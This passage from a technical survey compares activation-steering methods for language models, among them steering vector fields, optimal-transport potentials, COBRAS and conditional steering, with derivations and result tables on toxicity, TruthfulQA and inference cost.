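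The versions that Li and colleagues tested on four of these traits show where the gain comes from.

| Version, on Llama-2-7B | Average accuracy on four traits |
|---|---|
| No steering | 53% |
| Fixed vector, one layer | 58% |
| Fixed vectors, several layers | 61% |
| Vector field, one layer | 65% |
| Separate vector fields, several layers | 70% |
| One shared vector field, several layers | 86% |

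With the same number of layers, letting the direction vary adds seven to nine points. Sharing one score across layers adds another 16, so most of the method's advantage over a fixed vector at one layer comes from how it combines layers. CHaRS fits its toxicity clusters separately at each layer, so a clustered method might benefit from the same change.

Li and colleagues also replaced the curved score with a linear one, and accuracy on three traits fell to 51%, about the same as without steering. This shows the shared design needs a curved score. It isn't evidence against fixed vectors in general, because the ordinary difference of means reached 65% on the same traits.

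The advantage is smaller in open-ended text. GPT-4.1 rated the vector field's answers 2.86 on average, compared with 2.82 for a method called BiPO and 2.30 for difference-of-means vectors. BiPO also adds a fixed vector, but learns it from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. However, at a multiplier of 2, the BiPO vector for wealth-seeking put content about wealth into 24% of answers to unrelated questions, while the vector field did so in none of the 100 tested.

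### A potential from optimal transport

Optimal transport can also supply a score. A transport plan between samples is a table with one row per source example. A new hidden state has no row, so the plan alone doesn't give it a destination. CHaRS solves this by blending the rows of nearby clusters. The alternative is to learn a function defined at every point.

Take the ordinary distance as the transport cost instead of its square. The lowest total cost is then the 1-Wasserstein distance, and a theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein gives a second way to compute it:

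$$W_1=\max_f\Big(\frac{1}{|X_T|}\sum_{y\in X_T}f(y)-\frac{1}{|X_S|}\sum_{x\in X_S}f(x)\Big),$$

where $f$ may be any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The function that reaches the maximum is called a potential.

One half of the theorem is easy to see. For any plan $\pi$ and any allowed $f$, the rows and columns of the plan have fixed totals, so the difference in brackets equals

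$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\big(f(y_j)-f(x_i)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\|y_j-x_i\|.$$

No allowed function can therefore exceed the cost of any plan. If the two sides are equal, $f$ must rise at the maximum rate along the straight line from each source point to every destination the plan gives it. Its gradient on that line is the unit vector toward the destination, so we can use the gradient as a push.

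In the two-cluster example, a potential can be 0 at both source centroids and 4 at both target centroids. It increases as you move up from the large source cluster or down from the small one. Its average over the targets is 4 more than its average over the sources, which equals the transport cost.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, approximate the potential with a neural network. Training widens the gap between the two averages and penalizes gradients longer than 1 at random points between the sets. During generation, the method takes several small steps of size $\eta$, recomputing the gradient after each one:

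$$x^{(k+1)}=x^{(k)}+\eta\,\nabla f\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

The gradient gives a direction but no distance, so someone has to choose the size and number of steps. With squared distances, the optimal map also determines how far each point should go. The data don't determine the potential away from the transport lines. The network will produce a push for any new hidden state, but far from the examples that push depends on how the network extrapolates. Chen and colleagues train the potential together with other objectives, so their results don't measure what the transport part adds.

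This potential and the KAS score both maximize the gap between the average score of the target set and that of the source set, but under different limits on how the score may vary. The kernel version has an explicit solution, but the transport version needs training.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains a velocity field, a function that gives a direction of movement at each point, directly on the text the model should write, without matching the two sets. This requires example outputs for each concept, which CHaRS and KAS don't need.

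### The conditional bridge

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the transport plan but computes it between individual examples. Its method, COBRAS, starts from the Schrödinger bridge problem, which is to find the random paths that take particles from the source distribution to the target distribution while departing as little as possible from ordinary random motion.

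With finite samples, finding the start and end points of these paths is the entropic transport problem that CHaRS solves, with examples in place of clusters. Sinkhorn iterations again find the multipliers $u_i$ and $v_j$. To extend the plan to a new hidden state $x$, COBRAS gives each target example $y_j$ the weight

$$a_j(x)\;\propto\;K(x,y_j)\sum_i u_i\,e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}K(x,x_i),$$

where $K$ is a kernel that falls with distance. A target example therefore counts for more if it is near $x$ and if it has strong links to source examples near $x$. Source examples get weights $b_i(x)$ in the same way, and both sets of weights add up to 1. In flat space, the push would be

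$$d(x)=\sum_j a_j(x)\,y_j-\sum_i b_i(x)\,x_i .$$

This is a difference of means in which nearby examples count most. With equal weights, it is exactly $\Delta$.

COBRAS works on a sphere, because the lengths of hidden states at a given layer vary little. In the four models tested, the standard deviation of these lengths was 2.5% to 7.3% of their mean. The method rotates the hidden state in several steps without changing its length. It moves a state less if the state already points in the direction of $\Delta$.

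Dalili and colleagues compared COBRAS on toxicity with seven other methods, but not with CHaRS. The table gives mean toxicity, with the text's perplexity in brackets. ODESteer is an earlier method that repeatedly moves a hidden state toward regions where target activations are relatively more common than source activations.

| Model | No steering | DiM | ODESteer | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.255 (15.4) | 0.076 (75.6) | 0.188 (15.7) | 0.138 (15.3) |
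| Mistral-7B | 0.207 (18.5) | 0.167 (18.9) | 0.101 (21.1) | 0.096 (20.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.218 (18.6) | 0.152 (19.6) | 0.124 (19.8) | 0.107 (20.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 (22.2) | 0.119 (28.2) | 0.170 (22.3) | 0.114 (23.8) |

COBRAS improves on DiM most clearly on Qwen, where it has slightly lower toxicity and much lower perplexity. On Mistral and Llama, it removes more toxicity but raises perplexity more. Without a comparison at matched toxicity, we can't tell how much a stronger DiM push would reduce the difference in toxicity. ODESteer performs nearly as well as COBRAS on Mistral.

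On TruthfulQA, COBRAS had the best combined score for truthfulness and informativeness on all four models, beating DiM by 2 to 7 points and the next-best method on each model by 0.3 to 4.6 points. Dalili and colleagues also prove that if the transport costs become negligible and both kernels have the same fixed width, the push reduces to one that compares the density of the two sets around $x$ and no longer depends on the transport plan. It is unclear how much the plan contributes at the settings they used.

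Decoding was 32% slower with COBRAS than without steering. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps reduced the slowdown to 7% but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points. The transport plan also takes more computation as the sets grow, because its size is the number of source examples times the number of target examples. CHaRS avoids both problems by reducing each set to a few centroids.

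### Deciding whether to steer

COBRAS also includes a gate, which reduces the strength for prompts unlike the fitting data. It scores the last prompt token by its closeness to the examples and finds the share $r$ of reference prompts that are closer. The strength is then multiplied by

$$g=\min\Big(1,\;\frac{1-r}{1-p}\Big),$$

where $p$ is a chosen threshold. At $p=0.9$, most prompts get full steering, a prompt at $r=0.95$ gets half, and one further away than every reference prompt gets none.

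The gate can work without a bridge. Dalili and colleagues added a simpler gate, based on nearest neighbours, to COBRAS and three other methods, including a fixed vector, on Llama. With this gate, all four methods scored close to the unsteered model on general knowledge and mathematics, but lost 1.8 to 4.5 points on TruthfulQA. Protecting unrelated abilities is therefore largely a separate problem from choosing a direction.

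Conditional steering uses only this kind of decision. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) starts from a vector that makes a model refuse, which on its own makes it refuse harmless requests too. The method adds a second vector that represents a condition, such as a type of request. It compares the hidden state with this condition vector and applies the refusal vector only if the result falls on the chosen side of a threshold. The push is then either the full vector or zero:

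$$d(x)=g(x)\,v,\qquad g(x)\in\{0,1\}.$$

CHaRS always pushes a hidden state, in a direction that depends on the input. Conditional steering has only one direction, but it can leave a hidden state unchanged. In the two-cluster example, a condition that detects the large cluster can move it by $2\Delta=(0,4)$ and leave the small one where it is. This lowers the average squared distance to the targets to 4, compared with 12 for the best single vector. The small cluster is no longer pushed the wrong way, but it gets no closer to its target. A correct clustered map would reduce the average to zero.

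*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also keeps one direction, but learns a strength that varies continuously with the hidden state and can change sign. This solves the two-cluster example. With the strength $2-0.4a$, where $a$ is the horizontal coordinate, $\Delta$ moves the large cluster by $(0,4)$ and the small one by $(0,-4)$. This works because the two displacements lie on one line and the strength they need changes steadily across the space. The method would fail if one cluster had to move sideways, or if a third cluster at $(20,0)$ had to move up.

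*Learning to Steer* (2025) goes furthest, predicting the whole steering vector for each input. For each training input to a model that handles images and text, it computes a steering vector from a pair of contrasting prompts. A small network then learns to predict that vector from the input's hidden state. The method needs a known answer for every training input, which sets of unrelated toxic and non-toxic comments don't provide.

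### Which direct comparisons exist?

The methods differ in what they take for granted and in what a developer has to fit.

| Method | Main assumption | What it must fit or store |
|---|---|---|
| CHaRS | Nearby states need similar displacements, and short moves pair the right clusters | Centroids, a plan between clusters, a bandwidth |
| KAS | Distances to individual examples are informative | All examples and a kernel width |
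| Steering vector fields | The steepest rise in a learned score changes behaviour | A trained network |
| Transport potential | The potential remains sensible between the examples | A trained network with a limited slope |
| COBRAS | Direction matters and length doesn't | All examples, a plan between them, reference prompts |
| Conditional steering | One direction suits every input that needs steering | Two vectors and a threshold |

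Of these alternatives, only KAS has published scores alongside CHaRS on the same models and prompts, and those scores cover refusal and multiple-choice behaviour. Li and colleagues and Dalili and colleagues include difference-of-means vectors among their baselines but no clustered method. No one has compared these alternatives with Makarov's selective map, the clustered map with the best evidence on toxicity.

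Scores from separate papers can't be compared directly. *IDEEA* and the paper by Dalili and colleagues both report a combined TruthfulQA score for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but the unsteered score is 0.706 in one and 0.648 in the other, so the test conditions must differ.

COBRAS clearly beat Linear-AcT at reducing toxicity, but this is little evidence that it would also beat CHaRS applied at every layer. Dalili and colleagues' comparison probably used a much weaker form of Linear-AcT, perhaps at a single layer. Linear-AcT reduced mean toxicity by only 6% to 9% in their test, whereas it made toxic continuations four to seven times rarer in its developers' experiments. The full-strength method may be a closer match for CHaRS, because Makarov ran CHaRS at every layer with the original code and found it equivalent to Mean-AcT, a close relative of Linear-AcT, in all eight tests, within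 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.
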